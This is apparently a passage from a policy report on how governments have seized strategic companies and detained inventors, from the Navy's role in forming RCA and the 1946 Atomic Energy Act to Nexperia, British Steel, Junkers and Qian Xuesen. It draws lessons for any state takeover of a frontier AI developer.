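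Daniels tried to make the Navy's control of the stations permanent. While the Navy was running them, it bought the Federal Telegraph Company's stations and most of American Marconi's. By December 1918 it owned all but four of Marconi's, according to the Evening Post's *Marconi Wireless* (1918). At a hearing that month, Congressman Edmonds of Pennsylvania accused Daniels of using public money to do what the committee had refused to authorize. The committee unanimously shelved the monopoly bill in January 1919, and the stations still under wartime control went back to private operators on March 1, 1920. Historians differ on what happened to the stations the Navy had bought. White writes in *Big Business and Radio (1915-1922)* that Congress ordered the Navy to return them, but Howeth writes that the government still owned most of the coastal stations in 1919 and used them for commercial messages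 in the 1920s.

By then other Navy officials were planning instead to put long-distance radio under a private American company. The Alexanderson alternator, a machine that could send signals reliably across an ocean, had prompted the plan. General Electric had spent more than $1 million developing it. British Marconi offered just over $3 million for 24 complete transmitters and wanted exclusive use of the technology.

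According to Howeth's *The Navy and the Radio Corporation of America* (1963), two naval officers, Admiral William Bullard and Commander Stanford Hooper, met General Electric's directors in New York in April 1919. They argued that the sale would give Britain a monopoly on world communications, and Bullard told Owen Young, one of the directors, that President Wilson had taken an interest. The directors replied that they owed it to their shareholders to recover the money, and that no American radio company could buy the machine. But after more appeals to their patriotism, they broke off the talks with Marconi, though nobody had formally ordered them to. Howeth mentions no power Bullard had to stop the sale, and it remains unclear exactly what Wilson had told him to do.

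General Electric now had no customer for its expensive machine, so it agreed to help create a company that would buy it. American Marconi's general manager, Edward Nally, had learned from Hooper that the Navy meant to remove foreign control from American radio. Nally went to London with a General Electric lawyer, and after two months the parent company sold them 364,826 shares. The parent's directors were reluctant, but they believed Congress might otherwise legislate against foreign ownership. The Radio Corporation of America (RCA) was formed on October 17, 1919, and took over American Marconi's business a month later. Howeth writes that the only change for American Marconi's employees was the name on their paychecks. RCA's charter required every director to be a US citizen and limited foreigners to 20% of the voting stock. A naval officer presented the government's views at board meetings.

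This case shows how effective soft nationalization can be. The government got an American owner and a voice on the board, and kept the staff in place, without taking ownership of anything. Daniels had declined to sign an agreement supporting the new company because he feared it would create a monopoly. But the method worked with a foreign parent that expected worse from Congress and an American manufacturer that wanted good relations with the government. When the Dutch government intervened at the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia in 2025, the owner was less accommodating.

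The alternator technology also lost its value quickly. RCA planned a huge station on Long Island around ten alternators but built only about a fifth of the planned alternator facilities, according to White. Within a couple of years, smaller and more efficient vacuum-tube transmitters had made the alternator obsolete. The company and its engineers outlasted it and moved into broadcasting.

### Two British aircraft companies

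British ministers took two aviation companies from British owners during the Second World War. One was Short Brothers, which made the Stirling bomber and the Sunderland flying boat. Stafford Cripps, the Minister of Aircraft Production, considered the company badly managed, and in March 1943 he used a wartime defence regulation to transfer all its shares to the government. The seizure had little to do with acquiring technology, because the government already had the aircraft it wanted and was trying to improve their production.

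The case matters more for how the shares were priced. The shareholders argued that the government should pay extra because it had acquired control of the whole company. In 1948 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that each shareholder was entitled only to the market value of his own shares. Porcaro's example of a US takeover at the trading price assumes the same rule, though American courts would be free to decide otherwise.

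Power Jets is a better parallel for an AI developer. Frank Whittle, a Royal Air Force officer, patented a jet engine in 1930 and founded the company with private backers in 1936. An aircraft with his engine flew in May 1941. By then the government was paying for most of the work and had brought in larger manufacturers to produce the engine. Whittle himself suggested nationalizing the whole jet-engine industry, but Cripps took only Power Jets, for £135,500 in 1944, and left Rolls-Royce and the other engine makers in private hands. The directors had little choice, because the company depended on government money. Cripps did not need to threaten Whittle, whereas the Nazi government had threatened Hugo Junkers when it took over his aircraft companies in Germany.

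Whittle had given up his own shares to the government, and in 1948 he received an award of £100,000 for his inventions. Ministers turned the company into a research establishment that would not compete with private manufacturers. Whittle and many of his engineers resigned in 1946 because they wanted to design and build engines. Britain kept its lead in jet engines for a time because Rolls-Royce already had the technology. A government that took over the only company able to build something would have no other company to rely on if the engineers left.

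### Atomic energy

The US government built the atomic bomb through the Manhattan Project, a secret wartime program run by the Army. Companies such as Du Pont and Union Carbide operated the largest plants as contractors, on government property and with government money, so there was no private atomic industry to seize when President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on August 1, 1946. The act transferred the program from the Army to a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, and excluded almost everyone else from the field.

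The commission became the owner of all existing and future fissile material in the country, meaning the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Anyone who already owned some was to receive just compensation. Private companies could not own plants for making it, except research facilities too small to produce a significant amount.

Congress also barred patents on inventions useful only for producing fissile material or for atomic weapons, and the act revoked existing patents of this kind in return for compensation. The commission could declare other patents in the field important to the public interest and license them to others, with the owners receiving a reasonable royalty. The Chemical Foundation had licensed patents in a similar way, but under this act the inventors could be loyal Americans.

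The act's most far-reaching rules created a category called restricted data, which covered all information about making atomic weapons, producing fissile material or using it to generate power. Ordinarily, an official has to decide to classify a document, but restricted data was secret from the moment it existed, unless the commission decided that publishing it would do no harm. Read literally, the act applied even to a physicist who worked out a bomb design alone at home, though American courts have never settled whether the government could constitutionally enforce it against someone who had used no official secrets. A person who passed on restricted data with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

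The full monopoly lasted eight years. By the early 1950s, electric utilities and manufacturers wanted to build reactors, and officials worried that other countries would get ahead in civilian nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies own and operate reactors under license, see some of the secret data and patent civilian inventions. The government kept ownership of the fuel until 1964, when Congress let companies own it, and has never let them own nuclear weapons.

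The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is the closest precedent for a state monopoly on a technology that officials considered too dangerous to leave to the market. But Congress passed it after three years of wartime secrecy and before private companies had invested much in the field. A similar law for frontier AI would have to cover model weights and data centres that companies already own, and the government would have to compensate them, which Congress hardly had to consider in 1946. The law would also have to impose secrecy on a kind of research that companies and universities have been publishing for years.

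## Which strategic companies have governments taken over since 2020?

The Netherlands, Germany, Ukraine and Britain have all taken control of strategic companies since 2022. Their governments feared losing chips, fuel, aircraft engines or steel, and none acted because a product was dangerous. Other recent interventions have stopped short of a takeover. The United States has bought shares in companies such as the chipmaker Intel, and China has forced the sale of the AI company Manus to be reversed.

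### Nexperia

Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it in 2019, and Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, later became Nexperia's chief executive. In late 2023 Nexperia approached the Dutch economics ministry on its own initiative to discuss security concerns about the company, and the two were still negotiating changes to its governance in 2025.

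In the second half of September 2025, the ministry received reports that Zhang was improperly moving production capacity, money and intellectual property to a foreign company he owned. The minister, Vincent Karremans, described the allegations to parliament in the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), and added in written answers in the Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2025) that Zhang had wanted to dismiss European researchers and fellow directors. Zhang's lawyers have portrayed him as a successful entrepreneur coping with difficult geopolitics, according to The Independent's *Court orders investigation into China-owned chipmaker Nexperia*.

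On September 30, Karremans invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. It lets ministers forbid or require changes to goods, including equipment for making other goods. Karremans used it to give himself the power, for up to a year, to block or reverse decisions that might harm Nexperia's production or knowledge, according to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). The order covered Nexperia and about 30 subsidiaries, Jiemian reports. Karremans kept it secret until October 12, when others disclosed it.

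Baker McKenzie's *Dutch government uses rare emergency powers to intervene in Chinese-owned Nexperia* (2025) explains that Parliament wrote the law for national emergencies. There was no chip shortage in September 2025, but Karremans was trying to prevent one in a future emergency. He also said the order was not a takeover, which is partly right because a veto does not let a minister run a company.

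A court imposed the trusteeship. On October 1, other Nexperia directors asked the Enterprise Chamber, the corporate disputes division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, to investigate Zhang's management. The chamber granted immediate measures before hearing the other side, which it had never done before, according to Hennis's *Nexperia* (2025). It suspended Zhang, appointed a temporary director with a deciding vote, and transferred all but one of the shares to an administrator. Wingtech still owned the shares through a holding company but could no longer vote most of them.

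The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) denies that ministers had any part in Zhang's suspension. But the state joined the case as an interested party and explained its order to the judges. An AI developer's directors could start a similar process in a country with such a court, so the government would not have to ask for control itself.

The timing raised suspicions of American pressure. On September 29, the United States had published a rule extending export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms such as Wingtech. Karremans told parliament that American officials had played no role in his decision. But according to court papers, US officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would almost certainly need a new chief executive to get an exemption. Both accounts could be true, since the reports about Zhang arrived months after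 June.

China retaliated on October 4 by requiring an export licence for Nexperia's products. For several weeks this worked like a ban, though Karremans pointed out that it was not formally one. About 70% of Nexperia's shipments had come from a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. On October 29, the European carmakers' association warned that factories might stop within days, TTNews reported. Honda halted production of some cars. Karremans had designed his order so that production and exports would continue, but he had no power over China's export controls.

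China lifted the block after President Trump met Xi Jinping in late October. On November 19, after seven weeks, Karremans suspended his order as a constructive step and told parliament that the government was highly unlikely to use the law again. The suspension did not return the company to Wingtech, because the court's measures stayed in place.

In February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation and kept Zhang suspended. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* says the company had handled a conflict of interest carelessly and that there were signs it had stopped honoring agreements with the ministry. The court also stressed that the transfer of shares was not an expropriation because it was temporary.

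By then the Dutch headquarters had lost control of five Chinese subsidiaries. It booked $1.18 billion in one-off losses for 2025, more than half of a year's revenue, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). The Chinese side accused headquarters of cutting off its supply of wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are made. The Chinese side found other suppliers and restarted production at Dongguan.

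Both sides have since gone to court. Wingtech is suing Nexperia entities and managers in China for 8 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion, according to ABC Color's *La china Wingtech rechaza dividir Nexperia y revela demanda de 2.000 millones* (2026). It also wants $8 billion from the Dutch state, but legal experts think it is very unlikely to get that much, according to Cybernews' *Nexperia takes Wingtech and founder to court over alleged $2B damages*. Nexperia is suing Wingtech and Zhang in Amsterdam for what Wingtech says is $2 billion.

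On November 11, 2026, the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to stop obstructing Nexperia and to withdraw two claims in China, with fines of up to €300 million. The court also allowed the officials it had appointed to look for investors, who might buy a majority stake. According to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026), Wingtech calls the officials' plans expropriation and says the ruling has no effect in China, while the officials say they have not decided to reduce Wingtech's stake. If they sold a majority to outsiders, Wingtech, which has temporarily lost its votes, would permanently lose control of Nexperia.

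The Dutch intervention may have kept research and patents in Europe, which was its stated purpose, but it also contributed to the loss of the company's most important factory. A government that took over an AI developer might similarly control the headquarters but lose the company's operations abroad, including any copies of the model weights held there.

### Gazprom's and Rosneft's German companies

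Germany acted against Russian energy companies during the war in Ukraine, though it was not itself fighting. Gazprom Germania, a subsidiary of the Russian state gas company, traded gas and controlled Germany's largest gas storage facility. Shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Gazprom tried to give up the subsidiary through an opaque transfer, and the new owner ordered its liquidation. On April 4, the economics ministry appointed the Federal Network Agency, which regulates energy networks, as the company's trustee. The ministry acted under Germany's foreign trade law because nobody had sought the required approval for the transfer.

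Russia imposed sanctions on Gazprom Germania in May and stopped supplying it with gas. The company then had to buy replacement gas at much higher prices, using billions of euros in German state loans. The government renamed it SEFE and, in November 2022, after about seven months of trusteeship, nationalized it to prevent insolvency. It reduced the old share capital to zero and injected new capital, which made the state the only owner.

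Germany has kept two subsidiaries of Rosneft, the Russian state oil company, under trusteeship for more than four years. The Network Agency took control of them in September 2022 under an energy security law that parliament had amended that summer (Внешнеэкономические связи, *Активы «Роснефти» в Германии ушли под контроль государства*, 2022). The subsidiaries had stakes in three refineries, including one at Schwedt that supplies much of the fuel for Berlin and Brandenburg. Rosneft sued, but Germany's Federal Administrative Court upheld the trusteeship order in March 2023.

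The government renewed the trusteeship every six months until early 2026, when it switched to a new provision in the foreign trade law. By then it had another reason to keep the trusteeship, because without it the subsidiaries would have fallen under the European Union's own sanctions against their parent, according to Volksstimme's *Treuhandverwaltung für Rosneft Deutschland verlängert*. The present trusteeship has no end date, and Rosneft's lawsuit against it is on hold, according to *Rosneft-Klage gegen PCK-Treuhandverwaltung ausgesetzt* (2026).

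Rosneft still has title, but the value of that title is unclear because the company cannot vote and has no date for getting its votes back. Michael Kellner, a Green member of the German parliament, argues in MOZ's *PCK Erdölraffinerie Schwedt* that, with hindsight, the government should have expropriated Rosneft at once.

### Motor Sich

On November 6, 2022, more than eight months into the full-scale war, Ukraine took immediate ownership of shares in five companies under a law on wartime property. They were the engine maker Motor Sich, the oil companies Ukrnafta and Ukrtatnafta, the truck maker AvtoKrAZ and the transformer maker Zaporizhtransformator. The defence ministry became responsible for managing them. Officials said the state would either return the shares or pay for them after martial law ended, so the transfer of ownership resembled a requisition in some ways.

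Most of the owners were Ukrainian businessmen, but Chinese investors had bought a majority stake in Motor Sich, which makes helicopter and aircraft engines. Ukraine had frozen that stake long before the invasion to keep China from getting the technology, and the investors were already seeking billions of dollars in arbitration.

Ukraine's security service arrested Motor Sich's president, Viacheslav Bohuslaiev, then in his eighties, two weeks before the state took the shares. According to Sud.ua's *Kyiv Court of Appeal Remains Custody for Former President of Motor Sich*, prosecutors accuse him of planning to transfer 128 engines to Russia through a foreign company for over $62 million, and of supplying seven of them to an armed group in occupied territory. He is also charged with aiding the aggressor state and participating in a terrorist organization.

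In June 2026 a court extended his detention until at least August, with bail set at about 632 million hryvnias (more than $10 million). By then he had spent more than three and a half years in custody while the case continued. The European Union had separately imposed sanctions on him, but in October 2026 its court ruled for the third time that extending them was unlawful (Berezhna 2026, *Третє рішення на користь Богуслаєва*). That ruling does not settle the criminal charges, but it is a reason not to treat the accusations as proven.

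This is the only one of these cases in which a government both jailed a company's head and took the company. The state held him over alleged sales to an enemy, an ordinary wartime offence, and did not need to argue that his engines were too dangerous to be privately owned. It also took four other companies without arresting their heads at the time, so it evidently did not need the arrest to take the shares. But an arrest removes the person best placed to organize resistance inside a company.

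### British Steel

Jingye, a Chinese steelmaker, bought British Steel in 2020 for £70 million. The company's works at Scunthorpe, in northern England, had Britain's last two blast furnaces. In March 2025, Jingye began consulting on closure and said it was losing £700,000 a day. Blast furnaces are difficult to restart once they cool, and the government feared that Jingye would stop buying the raw materials needed to keep them running.

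Ministers recalled Parliament on Saturday, April 12, and it passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act that day. The act let ministers direct the company's operations and made disobedience punishable by up to two years in prison. Jingye remained the legal owner. In the earlier table's terms, this began as compelled production but came close to requisition as officials took charge of keeping the plant running.

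The National Audit Office, which checks public spending, put the cost of the arrangement at about £1.3 million a day, according to Eastern Eye's *Why the UK has taken British Steel back into public ownership*. By May 2026 the government had provided £484 million in working capital, according to Outlook India's *Why Britain's Steel Nationalisation Is Triggering A Diplomatic Row With China*. Talks with Jingye on a long-term rescue had failed, so ministers introduced a bill to nationalize the company. The bill became law on July 15, 2026, and the state took ownership the next day.

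An independent assessor will decide how much compensation Jingye gets for British Steel. The business secretary, Peter Kyle, said it might get nothing (NDTV, *UK Nationalises British Steel, Takes Control From China's Jingye*). Jingye calls the compensation on offer "virtually zero" and has begun consultations under an investment treaty between Britain and China (Global Times, *China's Jingye Group demands full compensation from UK over British Steel nationalization*, 2026). It was still demanding payment in late August (Arnoldi, *Chinese steelmaker Jingye warns UK government may deter more international investment*, 2026). China's commerce ministry said the decision to nationalise British Steel had damaged Chinese companies' confidence in investing in Britain (Legit.ng, *British Steel Nationalisation Sparks Compensation Battle with Chinese Firm*).

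### Control first, title later

| Case | Speed | Legal basis | Owner | Compensation | Foreign retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nexperia, 2025 | Veto within about two weeks of the reports; trusteeship a week later | 1952 goods law; court procedure for companies | Chinese | None so far; the owner keeps title | China blocked chip exports |
| Gazprom Germania, 2022 | Trusteeship within days; nationalization after seven months | Foreign trade law, then energy security law | Russian state company | Government reduced the old capital to zero | Russia cut off its gas |
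| Rosneft Deutschland, 2022 | Trusteeship at once; still in force | Energy security law, then foreign trade law | Russian state company | None; the owner keeps title | No direct reprisal identified |
| Motor Sich and four others, 2022 | Title at once | Wartime property law | Mostly Ukrainian; Chinese investors in Motor Sich | Return or payment promised after martial law | No direct reprisal identified |
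| British Steel, 2025–2026 | Control in a day; title after 15 months | Two new Acts of Parliament | Chinese | Assessor to decide, possibly nothing | Official protest and a treaty claim |

Outside Ukraine, every government first took control without taking ownership. They urgently needed control, and they could postpone the argument about price. They could also give up control as part of a deal. Karremans could suspend his order in return for Chinese concessions, whereas returning a nationalized company would have been much more awkward.

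Germany and Britain went on to take ownership after putting large sums into companies that could not survive without their support. This may be the most useful pattern for AI. At Anthropic's target valuation, a government would have a strong reason to prefer trusteeship to buying the company. But a frontier developer needs constant funding for computers and staff. If investors stopped providing it because they no longer controlled the company, the state would have to pay, and would then have the same reason to take ownership that Britain had at Scunthorpe. The price would probably be much higher, since a successful AI company is worth far more than a loss-making steelworks.

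### Whether foreign ownership made it easier

Most of the laws did not depend on the owner's nationality. Karremans told parliament that his order responded to Zhang's conduct and was not directed at China. Dutch directors can also bring a domestically owned company before the Enterprise Chamber. The British nationalization act covers steel companies generally, subject to a public-interest test. Germany's foreign trade law is the clearest exception, because it deals with foreign ownership and transactions.

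Foreign ownership almost certainly made these takeovers politically easier. Voters will more readily believe that a company might move its technology to China if a Chinese company owns it. Foreign owners also have fewer domestic shareholders and politicians to defend them. Ukraine took companies from its own citizens, but it was fighting for survival. None of these cases involved a democracy at peace taking a healthy company from domestic owners, which is what the United States would be doing if it seized a leading American AI developer today.

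The owner's relations with the government seem to matter as well as its nationality. In 2022 Germany also nationalized Uniper, a gas importer close to collapse, but its main owner was Fortum, a company controlled by the Finnish state. Germany negotiated the purchase and paid Fortum about €500 million for its shares, while Gazprom got no comparable deal. An AI developer on good terms with its government might expect treatment like Fortum's, even if the government was determined to have control.

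Foreign ownership also makes a takeover riskier, because the owner's government can retaliate. The US government would have less reason to fear retaliation if it seized an American AI company, although the company's investors and Congress might resist. Britain would have more difficulty with Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London and an American parent. British ministers might gain control of the local company and find, as the Dutch did with Nexperia, that much of what it needed to operate was in the owner's country.

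## When have states detained inventors, scientists and industrialists?

States have detained inventors, scientists and industrialists to get control of a company, to keep knowledge from a rival, to force people to work, and to punish them. The best-known cases occurred between 1933 and 1955, nearly all under a dictatorship or during a war or its aftermath. In these cases, officials' usual worry about a technology was that an enemy would get it, and they never confined anyone because an invention might endanger humanity.

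| Person | Purpose | Confinement | Legal basis | Result for the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugo Junkers | Control of his companies | Arrest in 1933, house arrest in 1934 | Emergency decree | Full ownership by 1935 |
| Ten German nuclear scientists | Keeping knowledge from rivals | Six months in an English house, 1945–1946 | No charge or trial | Learned how far Germany had been from a bomb |
| Qian Xuesen | Keeping knowledge from China | About two weeks in custody in 1950, then barred from leaving until 1955 | Immigration and passport laws | He went on to lead China's missile program |
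| Andrei Tupolev | Forced work | 1937–1941 | Law on counter-revolutionary crimes | A successful bomber |
| Sergei Korolev | Forced work | 1938–1944 | The same law | Work on rocket engines |
| Louis Renault | Punishment | One month in 1944 | Charge of dealing with the enemy | Took his company after he died |
| Mikhail Khodorkovsky | Political, with no emergency | 2003–2013 | Fraud and tax charges | A state company got his main oil fields |

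### Control of a company

Hugo Junkers, a German engineer, built the first all-metal aircraft in 1915. *Power and Initiative in Twentieth Century Germany* (Byers 2002) reports that he wanted to use his profits for research and disliked altering his designs to suit the military, and that state agencies took control of his works three times between 1916 and 1933. During the 1932 takeover, when his companies were insolvent, the Transport Ministry withheld payments to push him out of management. But he still owned most of the shares in the aircraft and engine companies, and he held 178 patents. The army wanted to pool the patents so that many factories could build the same aircraft once Germany rearmed.

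The Nazi government had stronger powers. After the fire at the Reichstag, the parliament building, in February 1933, an emergency decree suspended basic rights and allowed the state to confiscate property beyond the normal legal limits. In March Erhard Milch, the new state secretary for aviation and a former Junkers employee, demanded the patents and the removal of several employees he considered security risks. Junkers refused. Police then arrested three of his associates, including his son-in-law, and accused them of setting up communist cells. In late April they restricted Junkers's travel, saying he was a witness in a treason investigation. By then the investigation also threatened his son Klaus. The ministry meanwhile promised his companies orders if he cooperated. He signed the patents over on June 2.

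Milch wanted the shares too. Legal experts told him at a meeting on October 3 that a treason charge against Junkers was legally invalid, but he went ahead. Two weeks later police arrested Junkers, who was 74, in Bavaria and took him to Dessau, where his factories were. A prosecutor and the president of the local chamber of commerce kept him in a meeting from eight in the evening until two in the morning. They told him that criminal proceedings would start the next day unless he agreed to their terms. Junkers asked whether there was any point in negotiating over a diktat, and then gave up 51% of the shares, which the chamber's president held as trustee.

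Junkers had therefore surrendered the patents and his majority stake before his house arrest began. In February 1934, on his 75th birthday, police confined him to the Bavarian village of Bayrischzell, cut his telephone line and forbade him to contact Klaus or his lawyers. The ministry now wanted his remaining shares, and this time he refused to give them up. That summer the Reich Supreme Court refused to hear the treason case for lack of evidence. His lawyer wrote that the real question was "whether Germany is a state subject to the rule of law". The ministry responded by having the aviation law changed to let the state take over aircraft companies for "reasonable compensation".

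Junkers died of a heart attack in February 1935, and the ministry's pressure ended with his death. At the end of April his widow agreed to sell the remaining shares for nine million marks and the patents and licenses for another 3.5 million. Although this was formally a sale, the Deutsches Museum's guide to the company's archive, *FA 043 Junkers-Werke Teilbestand Propaganda Juprop* (2023), describes Junkers as having been expropriated in 1933.

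The German state gained a great deal. A new chairman converted the craft workshops to mass production, and by 1938 the company had more than 43,000 workers and was by far Germany's largest aircraft maker. The state lost Junkers as an inventor, and he spent his last years working on metal houses. That loss may have been small. Byers portrays Junkers as a poor manager whose designs had begun to fall behind, and the engineers and factories stayed in Dessau. A founder would have more bargaining power than Junkers did if her company could not develop its next product without her.

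### Ten scientists at Farm Hall

In the spring of 1945, an American mission searched southwestern Germany for the remains of the German nuclear program. Its officers worried that French troops might reach Werner Heisenberg's laboratory first, and they wanted to keep the equipment and scientists from the Soviet Union. By the end of June, the Allies had captured ten scientists, including Heisenberg and Otto Hahn, a co-discoverer of nuclear fission.

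The British held a group of German scientists from July 3, 1945, to January 3, 1946, at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge. The scientists ate well and had newspapers, a radio and a piano. The British hid microphones in their rooms, because the main purpose of holding them was to find out how close Germany had come to building an atomic bomb. Nobody charged them with a crime or brought them before a judge, and the legal grounds for holding them in England after Germany had surrendered were weak at best.

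When the scientists heard about Hiroshima on August 6, several of them did not believe it. Their conversations showed that Germany had been far from building a bomb. Heisenberg's first estimate of the uranium needed for a bomb was far too high, but about a week later he gave his colleagues a lecture with a much better one. He had learned from the radio that a bomb was possible, and he worked out much of the physics in custody. This suggests a limit to what any government can protect by confining experts, since other physicists could hear the same news and do the same calculations.

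The detention at Farm Hall kept these ten men out of Soviet hands, and they went home to the western zones of Germany. But the Soviet Union recruited other Germans, including the Nobel laureate Gustav Hertz, and had spies inside the American bomb program. It tested its own bomb in August 1949.

### Qian Xuesen

Qian Xuesen's case is a better test of whether confinement stops knowledge from spreading, because his confinement lasted five years and he then went to the country the United States had been trying to keep him from. Qian, whose name American officials usually spelled Tsien Hsue-shen, came to the United States as a student in 1935. He took his doctorate at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and helped found its Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In 1945 the Army gave him the temporary rank of colonel and sent him to Germany to question rocket scientists, including Wernher von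 Braun. By 1949 he was running a jet propulsion center at Caltech.

In June 1950 the Army revoked Qian's security clearance. Investigators believed he had belonged to a communist group in Pasadena before the war, though they never produced convincing proof. Qian announced that he would resign and made plans to visit China to settle family matters. Dan Kimball, the under secretary of the Navy, knew him personally and wanted him to stay.

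In August customs officers seized his luggage after packers reported papers marked "Secret". The papers turned out to contain nothing classified. Immigration officers still arrested him on September 7 and held him until he posted $15,000 bail on September 23, according to a Chinese account that the American negotiator Johnson (1955) recorded in *Telegram 354 from Geneva*.

The government then both ordered Qian to leave the country and forbade him to go. In April 1951 immigration officials declared him subject to deportation. But China was fighting the United States in the Korean War, and a 1918 passport law let the president stop foreigners from leaving. Congress put a similar power into the immigration law of 1952.

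During these years Qian could not leave Los Angeles County without permission, and the authorities watched him, but he went on working at Caltech. People often call this house arrest, which is too strong if the term means confinement to one's home. It was closer to an exit ban that applied at the county border as well as the national one. The restrictions were meant to let his knowledge of secret projects go out of date. Some of it must have, but he used the time to move into a new field, and in 1954 he published *Engineering Cybernetics*, a textbook on automatic control, which is useful for guiding missiles.

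By the summer of 1954 the United States was ready to let most Chinese students go home. A list discussed at the Geneva conference had 124 names, and 57 of these people apparently wanted to return. The Defense Department had so far found only one person, Qian, whom it could not permit to leave, according to the State Department's *Secretary of State to the United States Delegation at the Geneva Conference* (1954). The telegram added that "he no longer wishes to leave". In June 1955, however, he wrote to a senior Chinese leader asking for help to get home. He may have changed his mind, or he may have hidden his wishes earlier because he was under surveillance.

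China took up Qian's case when the two countries began talks in Geneva in August 1955. On August 7, the Chinese Foreign Ministry (1955) cabled its negotiator, Wang Bingnan, that he had been wrong not to rebut the American claim that all restrictions had ended, and cited Qian as a counterexample. Wang raised the case at length the next day. Johnson, the American negotiator, replied that Qian could go if he wanted to. Under Secretary of State Hoover (1955) reported in *Telegram 678 to Geneva* that the immigration service had already revoked Qian's restraining order on August 3, more than four months after it lifted the last of the other orders. Qian sailed from Los Angeles in September.

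Many accounts call this an exchange for American airmen captured in the Korean War, which fits the timing of China's August 1 announcement that it was releasing eleven airmen. But the State Department had insisted a year earlier that there must be no implication of an exchange of hostages, and Johnson mentioned no bargain in his record of the August 8 meeting. The two sides may have had an understanding that they chose not to write down.

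In 1956 Qian became the first director of the Fifth Academy, the defense ministry's new missile research organization. China launched its first ballistic missile, a copy of a Soviet design, in 1960. It successfully tested a missile of its own design in 1964 and fired one with a live nuclear warhead in 1966. The Soviet Union helped by supplying missiles, drawings and advisers until 1960, and China would probably have built missiles without Qian, though perhaps later.

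Holding Qian for five years may have delayed China somewhat, and it probably made the particular designs he had seen less valuable. But China mainly needed someone who could plan a research program and train engineers, and he was as good at that in 1955 as he had been in 1950. Holding him also did little to limit China's supply of other scientists. About 1,000 Chinese students had left the United States freely in 1949 and 1950, including Deng Jiaxian, who had just finished a physics doctorate at Purdue University and became a leading designer of China's nuclear weapons.

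The United States might also have kept Qian by leaving him alone. He had lived there for 15 years and, by most accounts, had applied for citizenship in 1949, although his wife later denied it. His treatment gave him a strong reason to leave. China took a similar risk when it barred the founders of the AI company Manus from going abroad. AI changes faster than rocketry did, so an AI researcher's knowledge of particular models should go out of date sooner than Qian's knowledge of particular missiles. Her ability to build a good research team would last longer than her knowledge of those models.

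### Forced work in Soviet prisons

From the 1920s to the 1950s the Soviet secret police ran prison laboratories, known as sharashkas, and staffed them with scientists and engineers from the camps. The two most famous inmates were Andrei Tupolev, the country's leading aircraft designer, and Sergei Korolev, a rocket engineer. Police arrested Tupolev in October 1937 and Korolev in June 1938, during Stalin's Great Purge. They charged both men under the criminal code's article on counter-revolutionary crimes, which covered sabotage and spying. The charges were false, and the Soviet authorities cleared both men in the 1950s.

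Tupolev led a team of prisoners in a Moscow design bureau, where they produced the Tu-2 bomber. It first flew in January 1941, and the government released him that summer, after Germany invaded. The police sent Korolev to a gold mine in Kolyma, in the far northeast, where he lost teeth to scurvy and nearly died. In 1940 they brought him back to work under Tupolev, and later moved him to a prison bureau for rocket engines in Kazan. The government freed him in 1944. Prisoners in these bureaus lived much better than those in ordinary camps, but they still faced the threat of being sent back to a camp.

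Imprisoning Tupolev and Korolev gave the government at best what it would have had anyway, because both were already working in state-owned institutes when the police arrested them. The Tu-2, designed in prison, was a good aircraft, but free designers such as Sergei Ilyushin and Alexander Yakovlev produced aircraft at least as important in the same years. Korolev's great successes, the first intercontinental missile and the first satellite, both came in 1957, 13 years after his release.

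The purge also killed people whose work the state needed. In January 1938 the state executed Ivan Kleimenov, who had directed the rocket institute where Korolev worked, and his deputy, Georgy Langemak. These executions suggest that the police were probably looking for enemies rather than trying to secure rocket expertise. The prison laboratories were a way to recover some of the talent they had locked up.

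### Louis Renault

Louis Renault's car factories near Paris made trucks for the German army during the occupation. On September 23, 1944, a month after the liberation of Paris, the French authorities arrested him for dealing with the enemy. He was 67 and ill. He spent part of the next month in Fresnes prison and died in a clinic on October 24, before any trial. His family blamed mistreatment by his jailers, but no court has confirmed this.

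In January 1945 the provisional government confiscated Louis Renault's shares and nationalized his company, a large carmaker, as a punishment for his conduct. The company soon had great success with a small family car, the 4CV, and the state kept a majority stake until the 1990s. But Renault had died before a court could reach a verdict, so the government had none to justify its actions. His heirs were still fighting the confiscation in court more than 65 years later.

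The state did not need to arrest Renault to take over his company, because a special decree authorized the takeover. As with Motor Sich in Ukraine, the state had separate powers to detain the owner and to seize the company. The Junkers case was different, because Milch needed Junkers's signature and used the arrest to get it.

### Telling a security reason from a political one

All these governments could point to a war, a rival power or an internal enemy, however implausibly. Russia had no such emergency to point to when armed agents arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky on his plane at a Siberian airport in October 2003. Khodorkovsky, the country's richest man and the head of the oil company Yukos, had given money to opposition parties and confronted President Vladimir Putin about corruption at a televised meeting. Prosecutors charged him with fraud and tax evasion.

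While Khodorkovsky was in prison, the government demanded billions of dollars in back taxes from Yukos and in December 2004 auctioned its main production company. An unknown firm won the auction, and the state oil company Rosneft bought that firm within days. Yukos no longer existed when Putin pardoned Khodorkovsky in December 2013, after ten years in prison.

Even in this case, legal rulings differed on Russia's motive. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2011 that Russia had violated Khodorkovsky's rights during his detention, but found too little proof that the prosecution was political. An arbitration tribunal in The Hague concluded in 2014 that Russia had mainly aimed to bankrupt Yukos and take its assets, and awarded the shareholders about $50 billion. The two bodies were answering different questions, and the human rights court required very strong evidence of bad faith, though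 an outside observer can reasonably accept weaker evidence.

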